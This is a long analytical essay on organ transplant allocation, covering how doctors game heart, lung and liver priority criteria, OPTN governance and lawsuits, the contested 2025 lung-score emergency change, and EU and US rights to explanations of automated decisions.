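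Blood test results are better criteria than a patient's ward because doctors can't change them as easily, but doctors can still influence them. The ethics paper mentions giving diuretics, which can raise creatinine, and starting dialysis before a patient's kidneys require it, though it says neither is likely to be common. Lung patients also have a reason to walk slowly on the six-minute walk test if they know that a poor result raises their priority.

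Before the 2018 rule took effect, Parker and colleagues wrote that systems based on therapy "will always be susceptible to manipulation", as quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*. They recommended an objective score for hearts. A score would also remove some of the sharp boundaries that make gaming so effective, because a small change in a patient's condition would change their priority only slightly. However, a score can still contain sharp boundaries, as MELD's dialysis rule shows.

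### Would secret criteria work better?

Doctors can only game criteria they know about, so the OPTN might reduce gaming by hiding them. A doctor who didn't know that a balloon pump qualifies a patient for status 2 would have to choose between the pump and drugs on medical grounds. Banks and tax authorities keep some of their fraud checks secret for this reason.

It would be hard to keep the criteria secret from hospitals, though. Hospitals supply the data, so they could see from the forms which facts might count, and they would soon notice which of their patients received hearts. A hospital with a hundred patients on the list would work out the criteria much faster than one with five. Transplant doctors also write the rules, as Drazner's time on the committee illustrates. Patients and small hospitals would be the last to find out, so secrecy might restrict gaming to insiders without ending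 it.

Secrecy would also make gaming harder to detect. Ran and colleagues could compare 25.5 percent with an expected 7.0 percent only because they knew the criteria and could apply them to earlier patients. The 2016 commenters needed to read the draft to give their warning. Federal law also requires the OPTN to let the public comment on its medical criteria. Some doctors need the criteria for honest reasons, such as telling a patient that an LVAD may mean a much longer wait for a heart.

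Experience with allocation out of sequence (AOOS) supports the same conclusion, since organ procurement organizations departed from the list under private thresholds that outsiders could not check. Anagnostides and colleagues report that AOOS fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began.

Publishing the rules has not been enough to close known loopholes. Jesse Schold and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a doctor could exploit the brief improvement in EPTS at the start of dialysis to keep a patient without diabetes eligible for the best kidneys for about five more months. The formula still has the same coefficients. Patients also can't all make equal use of a published rule. Heart patients are allowed to register at more than one hospital. Anagnostides and colleagues found that 2.16 percent did so, and that 80 percent of those patients received a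 transplant, compared with 73 percent of other patients. Earlier research found that patients who register at more than one hospital are more often white and college-educated.

The OPTN could publish the criteria and keep secret only which cases it will check. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that a patient's condition did not justify the device. In theory, a few audits are enough if the penalty is large. If the OPTN audited one case in 20, a penalty more than 20 times the gain from gaming would outweigh that gain on average. But this assumes that the board can recognise gaming. For the patient Khazanie and Drazner describe, both the pump and the drugs were defensible, so a heavy penalty might deter doctors from using pumps that patients need. Audits should work better against false records.

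### Models that expect people to respond

Many researchers want to replace the heart statuses with a model that learns from data. Anagnostides and colleagues support this but warn that a model trained on past patients would repeat the committee's 2016 mistake. It would learn that people with balloon pumps are in great danger and give them priority, which would lead hospitals to insert pumps in people who are in less danger.

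Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the basic version, a person wants a favourable decision from a model and can change some of their features, but doing so is a burden. For a heart patient, the burden is the risk and discomfort of the device. People just below the threshold will accept it, while those far below will not, because they would have to change too much. A designer who can estimate these burdens can predict who will respond and allow for it in advance.

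The usual shortcut is to retrain the model on new data after people have responded to it, and to repeat this until the results settle. They do settle under certain assumptions, but the resulting model isn't necessarily good for patients. If almost everyone near the threshold ends up with a pump, retraining may correctly remove the weight given to pumps, but by then hospitals will have inserted many unnecessary ones.

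Anagnostides and colleagues would therefore rely less on features that doctors control, such as devices and waiting time, and use causal methods to find features that make a patient's condition more urgent. But some patients have a pump because they would die without one, and a model that ignored pumps would underestimate their urgency. The paper also gives the doctors' side, that using a device to raise a patient's status can correct for something the rule missed. Making the model harder to game would also make such corrections harder.

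Strategic behaviour can distort the outcomes a model learns from as well as its inputs. Hospitals receive public grades that depend partly on deaths among their waiting patients, so they have a reason to remove a deteriorating patient from the list before the death counts against them. In the paper's data from 2010 to 2024, about 20 percent of heart patients left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals classified more than a third of these patients as too sick and nearly another third as "Other". Some of the removals were surely right, but a model that counted only deaths on the list would underestimate the danger to the patients hospitals removed.

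## Who may change the criteria and how patients can challenge them

Doctors who dislike an allocation rule can try to work around it, but changing it takes legal authority. In the United States, Congress, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the OPTN's board share that authority, and federal courts can decide whether they have used it lawfully. Patients have no such authority, but they can have contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision or the rule behind it and have it changed.

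### The legal chain in the United States

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 created the OPTN to match organs to people nationally by "established medical criteria," but left the criteria to a private nonprofit under a federal contract. Two years later, Congress required transplant hospitals to follow the OPTN's rules if they wanted payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs. This let a private body, in effect, write law for every transplant hospital. HHS responded in 1989 that it would not treat any OPTN policy as binding until the Secretary of HHS had approved it.

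In April 1998 HHS published the regulation now known as the Final Rule. At the time, a donated liver usually went to someone in the donor's local area, even if sicker patients were waiting elsewhere, and waiting times varied widely across the country. The regulation required the OPTN to share organs over larger areas and put the most urgent patients first. UNOS and many smaller hospitals objected that officials were making medical decisions, and feared that organs would go to a few large centres while local programs closed. Several states passed laws to keep organs from leaving.

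Congress delayed the regulation and asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to study it. In its 1999 report, the institute supported wider sharing of livers and stronger federal oversight. HHS then revised the regulation to leave more details to the OPTN, and the Final Rule took effect in March 2000. A few weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a bill to take away HHS's power over allocation, but it never became law.

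Under the Final Rule, the OPTN's board writes the policies and the Secretary can direct it to revise them. Policies must rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of organs and avoid waste. They may consider where a patient lives or is listed only as far as those aims require. Anyone may send the Secretary a "critical comment" about how the OPTN does its job, and the Secretary may reject it or order the OPTN to act.

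The 2023 reform act, which AST's *OPTN Modernization Updates* lists as Public Law 118-14, changed who could run the system by allowing HRSA to break up UNOS's old role. It did not give anyone else the job of writing the criteria.

The new board's terms began on 1 July 2025. That April, the American Society of Transplantation had said it was deeply concerned that eight board members representing patients and donors had resigned. The Final Rule reserves at least a quarter of the seats for patients, donors and their families, and about half for transplant surgeons and physicians.

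The board is elected by the OPTN's members, mainly hospitals, OPOs and other organisations, along with some individuals, rather than by patients on the waiting list. The board itself had approved the nominees for the May 2026 election of two officers, HRSA reported, and 60.6 percent of eligible members voted. The president and vice president were not up for election because their terms had been extended by a year, according to the OPTN. The board also fills vacancies between elections, most recently on 6 November 2026, after Andrew Courtwright resigned (OPTN news gives no reason).

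### Challenging a decision about one patient

If a patient thinks the formula understates their illness, only their hospital can request an exception. Doctors from other transplant hospitals review the request, and the hospital can appeal if they refuse it. A patient whose own hospital won't make the request has no equivalent way to challenge that decision and may have to register at another hospital. The boards that review heart requests approve over 95 percent of them, which suggests that persuading one's own doctors may be the harder step.

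Later changes to the rule can reduce the value of an exception a patient already has. When the lung weights changed in May 2026, existing exceptions stayed in force, but the points for each one fell in proportion to the new weights, according to the OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. Patients whose exceptions the lung review board had approved therefore lost some of those points without anyone reconsidering their cases.

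The UK's National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, considers liver patients who don't meet the national criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote, but a centre can't vote on its own appeal. Approval requires four votes. The panel looks for a better than even chance of surviving five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9 percent risk of dying within a year without a transplant or a poor quality of life that no other treatment can improve. Centres have 12 hours to respond in the most urgent cases, and the panel aims to decide the others within five working days.

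Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals, about 15 a year.

| Type of appeal | Appeals | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (92.9%) |
| Adults, other | 83 | 66 (79.5%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| All | 149 | 128 (85.9%) |

Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a transplant, and 90 percent of those were alive five years later. The panel seems to have chosen well, since the standard criteria would have excluded these patients. Twelve of the 19 adults it turned down had cancer.

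The approval rate is less informative about how easy it is to challenge a decision, because centres probably submit the cases they expect to win, and nobody counts the patients whose centres decided not to appeal. Approval alone also gives a patient no extra priority. An adult who joins the ordinary list this way is subject to the same allocation rules as everyone else, including the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) and its five-year limit.

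Exception boards and appeals panels can help when a rule fits one patient badly. Their reviewers cannot change the rule, so they can do little for a patient who thinks it is wrong for everyone in their position.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| US exception request | The patient's hospital | One patient's priority |
| UK National Appeals Panel | A liver transplant centre | Whether one patient may join the list |
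| OPTN public comment | Anyone | The rule, if the board agrees |
| Critical comment to HHS | Anyone | The rule, if the Secretary orders it |
| Federal lawsuit | A patient or hospital with legal standing | Either, though usually by forcing officials to reconsider |

When a rule is challenged in court, judges usually ask whether the agency stayed within the law, followed the required procedure and gave rational reasons, not whether another rule would be better. This standard is easy for agencies to meet, but three American cases show that a lawsuit can lead to a rule change even if no judge decides that the rule was unlawful.

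### A child and the age limit for adult lungs

In the spring of 2013, Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was close to death in a Philadelphia hospital. The rule at the time ranked patients aged 12 and over by the Lung Allocation Score. Younger children had priority for lungs from child donors, who are rare, and could get adult lungs only after the adults and adolescents in the area had been offered them. Her doctors believed they could trim adult lungs to fit her.

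Her parents argued that less urgent patients were getting lungs before her only because of her age. Defenders of the rule replied that the score had not been designed for young children, so there was no sound way to compare her with an adult. They also warned against making exceptions for families who could attract national attention, since each exception would deprive another patient of an organ. As in the Göttingen trial, nobody could identify that patient.

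Kathleen Sebelius, then Secretary of HHS, asked the OPTN to review the policy but refused to overrule it for one child. On 5 June, federal judge Michael Baylson ordered Sebelius to have the age limit set aside for Sarah. Five days later, the OPTN's executive committee kept the limit but let hospitals ask the lung review board to rank a child under 12 as an adolescent. Sarah received adult lungs on 12 June. They failed, but she had a second transplant three days later and went home in August.

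The OPTN made the exception permanent in 2014. The exception was sensible because it let doctors argue that a particular child could use adult lungs without assuming that the score worked for all children. But the OPTN first adopted it within days of a court order, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

### Miriam Holman and the local boundary for lungs

Miriam Holman was 21 and critically ill in a New York hospital when she sued HHS in November 2017. At the time, lungs went first to patients in the territory of the OPO that had recovered them, so lungs donated a few miles away in New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there before being offered to her. Her lawyers argued that this broke the Final Rule because the territories had been drawn for recovering organs and had no medical relevance to ranking patients.

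Keeping flights short and giving smaller hospitals a supply of organs are reasons to consider distance, but they don't justify a boundary that puts a patient 100 miles away ahead of one five miles away. HHS asked for an urgent review, and within a week of the lawsuit the OPTN's executive committee replaced the territories with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The OPTN took public comments afterwards and made the change permanent in 2018.

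Neeraj Sinha does not think the new boundary was an improvement. In his 2026 comment to the OPTN, he calls the circle a crude way to achieve equity, because the same radius takes in many more donors in some regions than in others. He wants each hospital's first area to contain a similar donor population. He also thinks the old territories discouraged hospitals from listing patients who were too ill to benefit, since few local lungs would become available in time. That effect is plausible but hard to test, and it would be an odd reason to keep boundaries that nobody had designed for that purpose.

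### The hospitals' case against wider liver sharing

The liver rule also relied on local territories, along with 11 larger regions. In December 2017 the board adopted a modest compromise to widen sharing. Before it took effect, patients in New York, California and other areas with long waits sued, and HRSA told the OPTN that it had not justified the boundaries under the Final Rule. The board abandoned the compromise and in December 2018 adopted a rule based on circles of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles. The sickest patients within 500 nautical miles would receive offers before less urgent patients close to the donor.

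Hospitals in the South and Midwest and several patients sued in Georgia. They argued that the liver allocation policy would move livers away from areas with good donation rates but poorer patients and worse access to care. They also argued that the process had been rushed and that HHS should have referred the policy to an advisory committee and published it in the Federal Register for comment. HHS and the OPTN replied that patients in some areas had to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before getting a liver, and that the Final Rule was meant to correct this.

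The new rule was in effect for about a week in May 2019 before the district judge suspended it pending an appeal. In September the appeals court held that the regulation did not require the extra steps for a policy of this kind. In January 2020 the district judge refused to block the rule on the remaining grounds, and it took effect again that February, after the hospitals had delayed it by almost nine months.

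Murnaghan and Holman got the policy changed within a week, because officials had to respond before a named patient died. The hospitals lost, although they represented many more patients and had a detailed case about procedure. Both sides in the liver dispute could describe real patients who would be harmed, so a court had good reason not to choose between them. But the contrast means that quick legal relief favours people who have lawyers, publicity and a grievance that can be told as a single story.

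### How the lung committee came to be overruled

The cases over geography pushed the OPTN towards wider sharing, and the 2023 lung score went further by removing the 250-mile boundary. By the autumn of 2025, HRSA wanted to reverse part of this shift, after its preliminary analyses had linked the new score to a rise in allocation out of sequence (AOOS).

According to the OPTN, its lung committee was still planning how to help patients with blood type O on 14 October. The board then redirected the committee to allocation out of sequence (AOOS). By 30 October, members were looking at simulations that gave more weight to placement efficiency and preparing advice for a board meeting on 7 November (OPTN, 2025).

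In its advice, the committee said it would keep looking for a policy that reduced the number of hospitals near the top of the match run without raising deaths. It wanted the OPTN's working group on AOOS to produce a strategy for all organs, and it asked the OPTN to implement efficiency measures the board had already approved. It also offered a short-term trial of extra points for efficiency. The OPTN (2025) reports that the board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November.

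On 17 November the committee voted 12 to 0 to recommend no change while the OPTN monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on acting. Nine members voted for a 15 percent weight with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the 15 percent weight as an emergency action. According to the OPTN summary of that meeting, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time. The resolution printed in the summary raises the weight but does not mention the new distance scale, which was part of the committee's fallback and took effect with the weight. The scale accounts for most of the effect on distant patients.

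It isn't entirely clear who started the process. The November summary refers to an October directive from the board, but according to the executive committee's February 2026 record, the board acted in response to direction from HRSA (OPTN (2026)). HRSA can give such directions. If it did so here, people who objected to the change needed to persuade HRSA at least as much as the board.

### The arguments for acting and for waiting

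HRSA's main reason was non-compliance. Its representatives reminded the committee how many patients OPOs had skipped and said that allocation had to be orderly rather than arbitrary. This argument is serious because a skipped patient has lost an offer that was due under the published rule.

HRSA also pointed to legal liability. One representative said that the OPTN's legal costs were rising, which took money away from patients, and that the government considered it intolerable to allow or encourage such liability. But a higher weight on distance reduces this risk only if OPOs then skip fewer patients, and it may create another, since Holman and the liver patients had sued because geography counted for too much.

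HRSA said that the score was designed to be adjusted. If the new weight caused harm, the OPTN could change it again, and reliable results would be available after about two months. The SRTR's representative cautioned that few lung patients die on the list in any short period, so even a real rise in deaths might not be statistically visible for some time, especially among small groups such as very short patients. Undoing a harmful change quickly would therefore mean acting on weak evidence, as the committee was already being asked to do.

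Committee members thought the evidence did not yet justify a change, since AOOS was already falling and nobody had shown that the distance weight caused AOOS. One member asked for data on whether skipping a patient raised that patient's risk of death, to compare this harm with the harm from the new weights. Others wanted three to six more months of monitoring.

Members had also spent more than a year on other ways to speed up allocation, such as giving hospitals better information for deciding on offers. The board had approved these measures, but the OPTN had not implemented them. This was perhaps the committee's best argument, because the measures addressed delay directly without taking points from anyone.

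According to the OPTN summary, a patient representative was also concerned and asked for a monitoring period so that the committee could see the real effects before any permanent change. A transplant physician later argued in an anonymous comment that HRSA should have enforced the existing rule before changing it.

When the board voted, it had HRSA's latest figures, which showed lung AOOS close to its level before the 2023 score. Members discussed whether the improvement would last once the scrutiny ended, which is a reasonable worry, and what the decision would mean for restarting work on similar scores for other organs. A possible relapse justified preparing a change and watching the data, but it gave little support for calling the situation an emergency.

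### Was it an emergency?

The OPTN normally asks for public comments before it adopts a policy. Under its emergency procedure, the board can act first but must seek comments within six months of the change taking effect. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts a permanent version.

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN in February 2026 with the support of 17 other organisations. It asked when the change would take effect, when the public could comment and why the board had overridden its experts (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). The foundation later said that the OPTN had acknowledged the letter but had not answered it (Lung Transplant Foundation).

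Part of the delay may have been organisational, as the board was temporarily unable to conduct official business in March, according to the OPTN (2026). Even so, a patient on the list could have learned in November that the order would change and still not have known in February when it would happen.

The Lung Transplant Foundation claims on its campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), that the process was unprecedented and broke with decades of protocol. That goes too far, because in both the Murnaghan and Holman cases the OPTN changed lung policy within days and took comments later. However, those changes responded to lawsuits by dying patients, whereas no particular patient's life depended on having the new distance weight by a certain day.

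A better comparison is the emergency action of June 2026, which experts requested to address a specific and imminent danger. One patient had caught HIV from a living donor and another had died of West Nile virus, in both cases because tests done weeks before the donation had missed the infection. After consulting the kidney, liver and living donor committees, the OPTN's committee on disease transmission asked to shorten the testing window to seven days. It sought emergency action because the next West Nile season would start before a normal comment period ended. The board approved both changes by 25 votes to 2, the OPTN reports.

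Sinha argues that the lung change can't have been urgent because it took nearly six months to implement. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because changes need programming, training and notice. Even the new testing rules did not take effect until 17 August, two months after the vote on them. But the lung change took effect on 7 May 2026, 168 days after its vote, and the comment period that followed lasted only about six weeks. The OPTN could have held the comment period during those 168 days without delaying the change.

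### The comments and the board's silence

The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July. According to the OPTN, its president told the board that this was slightly longer than usual and encouraged members to publicize it. For part of the period, an error on the web page kept visitors from seeing comments submitted after 22 May. After a board member raised the problem in June, an HRSA official said it was a technical fault and had it corrected.

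The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) strongly opposed the change. ISHLT (2026) argued that AOOS had also risen for livers and kidneys after the OPTN widened sharing in 2020 and 2021, so the composite lung score was not the specific cause. This argument partly supports HRSA's case, because if wider sharing drives AOOS, giving more points to nearby patients might reduce it. The society's stronger point is that lung AOOS had already returned to its earlier level, leaving little for the new weights to fix.

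The society also complained that the OPTN had not completed modelling requested by the lung committee, and that the change might violate the Final Rule's limits on geography. The regulation does allow distance to count where other aims require it, so a court would have to ask whether 15 percent was needed when compliance was already improving at 10 percent. ISHLT asked the OPTN to reverse the change, publish the missing analyses, hold another comment period and set clear standards of evidence for future emergency actions.

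Patients objected for more personal reasons. William Simmons, who has a lung disease caused by a rare mutation and nearly died waiting for his transplant, wrote that patients in his situation would die under the new weights. The foundation's letter had also said that the change would increase deaths on the waiting list. The simulated rise in deaths was too small and uncertain to support such firm predictions, but the fear is reasonable for hard-to-match patients, who were the most likely to lose offers.

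By the time the foundation partnered with ISHLT, nearly 350 people had commented through its online platform, and it hoped for 500 (Lung Transplant Foundation). The platform supplied a template letter that people could send within a minute. Hundreds of similar letters show that many patients and families cared about the change, even if they repeat many of the same arguments. People also learned from the template about a decision that few would have discovered from the OPTN's meeting records.

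Opponents say that the committee unanimously opposed the change but seldom add that, in a second vote, nine of its members chose the version the board adopted. In their notices to members, HRSA and the OPTN described the change as supporting compliance and did not mention the committee's first vote. The second vote was advice about how to limit the damage if the board went ahead, so it would be wrong to count it as support.

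The board does not appear to have announced a decision since July. The open-session agendas for its meetings on 16 July (OPTN (2026)) and 20 August (OPTN (2026)) have no lung item, though both meetings also had closed sessions. In August the board discussed a policy defining organ offers, which deals with AOOS more directly, and planned to send it out for public comment in September. Its votes on 6 November included two policies on patient safety and donor families.

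The emergency change expires twelve months after its effective date so, counting from 7 May 2026, the 2023 weights would return in May 2027 unless the board acts first. To judge whether the new weights worked, the board will need lung figures from before and after the change. In June, a board member asked for a public dashboard showing AOOS by organ for this purpose, and HRSA said it was still developing one.

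### Who has the better claim to decide?

The lung committee had the strongest claim to decide the most important question in November 2025, whether a higher weight on distance would make OPOs follow the list without causing more deaths. The question is mainly factual, and the members knew the data and the daily work of transplantation. But specialists work at hospitals that gain or lose organs when a rule changes, and in 1998 many in the profession defended local priority partly to protect their own programs. In 2026, HRSA proposed new conflict-of-interest forms for board and committee members, which should make such interests easier to see but cannot remove them.

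The committee's expertise gives it less authority to decide how many points a child or a past organ donor should get. Patients have more right to decide this because they live with the result, but they don't all want the same thing. Someone with type O blood in the West may lose offers under the new weights, while a patient close to many donors gains them. The patients who write comments don't fairly represent either group. Giving patients more seats on the board and its committees would help more than collecting more letters after a vote, if those members stay and have some influence. The eight resignations in 2025 suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

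The board has the clearest legal right to choose between these claims, and it is the only body in the OPTN that has to consider every organ at once. Hospitals and OPOs elect the board, which gives it a mandate from the people who must carry out the rule. Its mandate from patients waiting for organs is much weaker, so it owes them an explanation of why it rejects expert advice. The board voted 30 to 2, but the brief summary of its discussion does not answer the committee's objections one by one.

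Officials can answer for the system to an elected government, and they can correct a profession that protects its own interests. In 1998 HHS pressed for wider organ sharing against strong opposition from hospitals, and the Institute of Medicine largely agreed with HHS. In 2025 HRSA pressed in the other direction, again against most of the specialists. The government had the same authority both times, but in 2025 no independent body had studied its argument before patients' places in line changed.

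Congress has the best democratic claim to set the basic aims of allocation, since everyone who might need or donate an organ is represented there, but it has mostly avoided doing so. The Final Rule lists conflicting aims and leaves others to balance them, and when HHS chose a balance in 1998, members of Congress defended the hospitals in their own states. Legislators are also too slow to adjust a distance scale. They could reasonably decide how much geography should count relative to urgency and leave the numbers to the OPTN.

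Courts are the worst placed to choose the weights, because a judge hears from the patient who sues but not from the one who would lose the organ. They are better at making officials follow their own procedures and give reasons. If a patient had challenged the lung change in November 2025, the most useful order would have required the OPTN to take comments and finish the missing modelling before May.

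## What explanation requirements for AI would add

Sarah Meredith used a calculator built by outside researchers to learn how the UK liver score treated someone like her. Because a nurse took an interest in her letter, Katherine Screws found out that her hospital was declining intestines. Both got their explanations largely by luck. Some newer laws, most of them European, give people a right to an explanation when a computer has influenced a decision about them.

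### Legal rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes about them without real human involvement, if the effects are serious.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what customers must be told about automated credit assessments, in a judgment summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm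 is not enough. A firm that claims trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The explanation must also be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

By this standard, publishing the MELD formula would not explain a patient's rank, but showing the line-by-line calculation of that patient's score would come much closer.

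Whether the GDPR covers organ offers is less clear, because a surgeon decides whether to accept each organ. But the surgeon decides only for patients who get an offer. When a liver goes to someone near the top of the match run, nobody has considered the patients further down, so they can argue that the computer alone made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court also held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

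The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision using an AI system's output. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It could matter more in transplantation, because doctors are involved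 in so many of the decisions.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*. That summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. It also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. For now, a European patient would have to rely on the GDPR.

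Even after 2027, an organ allocation system might not be on Annex III's list of high-risk AI. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that allocates limited hours of home care. Its examples for public services and emergency triage do not include organ allocation, though a public body rationing livers is doing much the same thing as one rationing home care. The Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system off the list. The draft is not binding and has no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

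Article 86 also does not cover AI systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, which the Act lists in a different annex.

The United States has no general equivalent. A 2024 HHS rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", but it doesn't entitle patients to an explanation. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule also covers non-automated tools, so it would apply to a kidney equation with a race term whether or not the equation counts as AI.

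### Is a regression score an AI system?

Neither the AI Act nor the 2025 judgment binds the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR. The UK liver score is still a useful test of the Act's scope, because health services everywhere use this type of model.

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), this includes systems that learn from records with known outcomes during development, even if they don't go on learning afterwards. This seems to describe the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which NHSBT's statisticians fitted to the records of past patients. A system that only follows rules people wrote, such as sorting patients by registration date, would fall outside the definition.

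The same guidelines exclude systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that such models don't go beyond "basic data processing", and treats many years of use as one sign of this. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) calls the guidelines "explicit" on this point. A health service wanting to keep its liver score outside the Act could cite this passage, since survival regression is decades old.

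The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) interprets the passage more narrowly. It argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it helps an optimisation run better, and that the Act still covers regression used to make decisions about people. It also calls the argument from years of use "bizarre".

The council's reading is better. The Commission's examples are about speeding up physics simulations and sharing out satellite bandwidth. The simple predictors it excludes elsewhere, such as last week's average temperature, are much cruder than a survival model with 28 inputs. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the broader exclusion prevailed, a health service could avoid the duty to explain by choosing an older method, and older methods produced nearly all the disputes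 described so far. The GDPR doesn't have this problem, because it applies to automated decisions about people regardless of the method.

### Four explanations for one patient

Suppose an EU country ranked its liver patients by MELD 3.0. A man named Dunn has the same blood results as the man in the earlier MELD example, so he scores 24. A liver he could have used goes to a patient at the same hospital who scores 27, and Dunn asks why. The hospital could give him four kinds of explanation.

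| Kind of explanation | What the hospital tells Dunn | Complaint it answers | Complaint it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly readable model | "Here is each line of your score. It adds up to 24, and the other patient had 27." | "Someone must have got my score wrong." | "The sickest patient shouldn't always come first." |
| Feature attribution | "You score 12 points more than a typical patient, mostly because of your kidneys and low sodium." | "Nobody took my kidneys into account." | "My exhaustion should count too." |
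| Counterfactual | "You would have ranked first if your creatinine had been 2.1 instead of 1.5." | "I have no idea how close I was." | "I shouldn't need failing kidneys to get a liver." |
| Documentation | "The score estimates the risk of death within 90 days. It comes from the records of American patients and does not predict survival after a transplant." | "Nobody will tell me what this score is for." | "Why didn't I get this liver?" |

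When people can read a model, its calculation is a complete explanation of its output. They mostly use attributions and counterfactuals to explain models they can't read.

A feature attribution divides the difference between a patient's result and some baseline among the inputs. One common method, Shapley values, switches the inputs from the baseline to the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the result. Suppose the baseline is the hospital's "typical patient", who scores 12.2. Dunn's unrounded score is 24.2, so the method divides a difference of 12 points among the inputs.

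| Input | Typical patient | Dunn | Share of the 12-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Sodium | 137 | 132 | 3.0 |
| INR (clotting) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Bilirubin | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Albumin | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

(The shares add up to 11.9 because of rounding.) Clotting gave Dunn the most points in the line-by-line calculation, but it comes third here because the typical patient's blood also clots slowly. Both accounts are correct, but the second depends on a baseline that someone at the hospital chose. Dunn would probably prefer a comparison with the patient who got the liver, but that would reveal that patient's test results.

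Counterfactuals are good at exposing a factor that people may object to. If the hospital used the TBS, a young patient might learn that she would have ranked first had she been 62. She would not learn that from a list of factors that includes age. Meredith could make this kind of comparison with her calculator.

UK patients would have learned about the five-year limit only from documentation. An attribution for a young patient would divide a prediction among its inputs without showing that the prediction leaves out most of her future. But documentation is the least personal of the four, and a patient who wants to know about one liver may not think to read it.

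None of these explanations covers what happens outside the score. If Dunn's surgeon turned down a good liver for him last month, Dunn could receive all four explanations and still not know. Article 86 extends to the main elements of a decision, but only if the decision was based on an AI system's output, and a surgeon's refusal usually isn't.

### How counterfactuals can help hospitals gain priority

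When a bank refuses a loan, a counterfactual is often useful advice. The customer can pay off a debt and apply again, and the bank gets a safer borrower. Dunn, however, would have to get sicker to move up the list. An equally accurate counterfactual is that he would have scored 31, and ranked first, if he had been on dialysis twice that week. His doctors could therefore put him on dialysis before the next liver is offered, even if his kidneys don't need it.

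Because the MELD formula is public, a patient's doctors could work out a counterfactual explanation themselves. Counterfactuals would reveal much more if the model were secret. Each one shows a change that would have been enough for the patient to get an organ offer, so a large hospital could collect its patients' explanations and work out which treatments raise priority. A legal duty to give counterfactuals could therefore reveal part of the secret model, mainly to the hospitals best able to exploit it.

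The operator could restrict counterfactuals to facts that doctors can't change, such as age and blood type. This would still expose many of the factors people find unfair. But for Dunn it would leave out creatinine and dialysis, which are the most informative answers to his question. Reducing the weight on treatments in the score, where this is medically safe, would be better than hiding that weight from patients.

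### AI systems tested for transplant decisions

Researchers have begun testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on decisions that formulas and committees now make. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave OPTN records of kidney donors and patients to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

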